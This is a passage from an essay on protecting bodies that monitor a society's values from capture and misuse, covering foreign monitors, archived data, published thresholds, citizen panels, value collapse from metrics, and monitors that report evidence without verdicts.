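Having monitoring bodies in several countries is the best protection against political appointments and prosecutions, because a government cannot choose a foreign organisation's director and will find it hard to put its staff on trial. International courts can also help. Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greece's statistics office, won his case at the European Court of Human Rights after losing it in the Greek courts. But a government can still limit the data that foreign bodies collect. The economist Alberto Cavallo could measure Argentine inflation from abroad because shops post their prices online, whereas a foreign monitor of values would have to interview people, which a government can forbid. A government can also dismiss unwelcome findings as foreign interference. And if the same few AI systems influence every country, the values of the staff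 at all these bodies may shift in the same direction.

Archived raw data would let later researchers check a captured monitor's work. The Soviet archives preserved the 1937 census results, but the government that had suppressed them also controlled access for half a century. Copies should therefore be kept in several countries. They should not contain names, because a file showing who privately opposes the government would be useful to the police.

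If a monitor publishes its methods and alarm thresholds in advance, or deposits secret ones with independent institutions, a new director cannot quietly adjust them to suit the results. Matsumoto similarly promised the Senate that career staff would approve any change to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' methods, and that the bureau would announce it beforehand along with the supporting research. Such a promise makes interference easier to see, but a later commissioner could break it. It also doesn't help if the people who chose the original methods were biased.

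Mixed funding makes it harder for one angry funder to close a monitor. Pierson and colleagues' project is a small example, since three foundations and the American Statistical Association pay for it. But private funders have interests too. An association of statisticians has reason to want well-funded statistical agencies, and a foundation that campaigns on a moral issue might hope for a particular finding about it.

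Citizen panels chosen by lot are hard to pack with loyalists. Sahoo proposes that such panels set the thresholds for his index, but admits that organised interests within a community could capture them. He suggests rotating members, independent facilitators and outside oversight, but doesn't consider any of these a guarantee. Panels offer even less protection against value drift, because a random sample of a society whose values have changed will mostly share the new values.

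### When the monitor is the danger

All of these safeguards make sense only if the monitor deserves protection, and a body with the power to declare values corrupt could itself be used to persecute people. From 2017, Chinese authorities in Xinjiang detained perhaps a million Uyghurs and other Muslims, most of them without trial. Officials described the detainees as infected by extremist ideas and in need of re-education, in effect claiming to have found corrupted values and to be correcting them. The authorities' software flagged some ordinary religious behaviour as suspicious.

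Officials could misuse the definition of value corruption. It covers changes that people would have had good reason to reject, so an official can tell a convert that she has been manipulated and treat her denial as further evidence. Officials could also cite the need for early warning to justify reading private messages or recording what everyone believes. Others can later use such records for purposes their makers did not intend. Before the Second World War, the Dutch population register recorded people's religion for administrative reasons, and the German occupiers later used it to help find Jews.

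A well-meaning monitor could do less visible harm by treating every departure from present values as suspect. Ammann regards blocking legitimate value change as a risk alongside manipulation. She argues that people lose part of their freedom to shape their own lives when society stops them from pursuing values they cannot yet fully appreciate, as Daniel did when he set out to understand jazz. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people have often been wrong about morality and should therefore protect their ability to change their minds.

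One commenter on Ammann's account objected that people do not want their deepest values to change at all. On this view, what she calls legitimate value change affects only views about how to realise those values, such as how to organise society. A monitor could then safely guard the deepest values and leave the rest alone, but it would need a list of them, and nobody has one. The commenter conceded that people are confused about which of their values are the deepest, and a slaveholder, for example, might have listed racial hierarchy.

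Measurement can narrow values even if the monitor never forbids anything. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value collapse. As Ammann explains it, people pay attention to what they value, and a metric sharply defines only part of it. For example, students who want to become educated start to watch their grade average, which measures little of their curiosity or wisdom. They then pay less attention to those qualities, so they are less likely to notice what the average leaves out and correct for it. Unlike people who game a metric, these students have come to care about the number and are not trying to deceive anyone.

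An index of healthy values could have the same effect on a country. If it rewarded a wide spread of opinion, schools might teach children to take up distinct positions and neglect patience or mercy, which the index does not cover. The monitor's staff could also stop looking for kinds of corruption that their indicators don't measure. Ammann does not reject metrics, since numbers let people compare and combine information from many places. She also allows that some metrics might leave people's ability to notice mistakes intact. A monitor could reduce the danger by publishing its indicators separately, without a ranking or a total, and by regularly asking people what the indicators miss.

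Sahoo sees a related problem in asking what a community's values are, because the official answer can freeze an identity that its members are still arguing about. He also accepts that a community might legitimately choose a way of life that lowers its score on his index. He would respect that choice while preserving the means to reverse it.

### Publishing evidence without verdicts

A monitor could avoid some of these dangers by publishing what it finds and never declaring a value corrupt. It might report, for example, that hostility to a minority had risen by 12 points, that known causes explained 5 of them, and that a ministry had secretly paid for television dramas about the minority's crimes. Courts, journalists, voters and foreign governments would argue about what the findings meant. Officials could not cite the monitor to call a group's beliefs corrupt, and people who had changed their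 minds for good reasons would not have to defend themselves against an official verdict.

This restraint would not protect the monitor from capture. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes job figures without saying whether the president's policies are working, and Georgiou reported a deficit without saying who had caused it. The restraint would not make the monitor neutral either, because someone has to decide which minorities and which moral questions to ask about. Politicians could also present any unexplained shift they disliked as proof of manipulation.

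The main drawback of a monitor that reports evidence without issuing verdicts is that its readers may see no problem in what it reports. If most citizens already want a minority gone, a report of growing hostility could encourage them. Such a monitor also cannot trigger restrictions automatically, so any response has to wait until somebody else is convinced, which may happen too late to reverse the corruption.

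That drawback is worth accepting where the alternative is an official power to restrict beliefs, since a captured monitor could use that power to make corrupted values permanent. The monitor can still state conclusions that a court could check, such as who paid for a campaign, whether its claims were false and what happened to people who objected. It could also have the power to order further measurement when an indicator crosses its threshold. A false alarm would then lead only to another survey, and people would remain free to keep the values in question.
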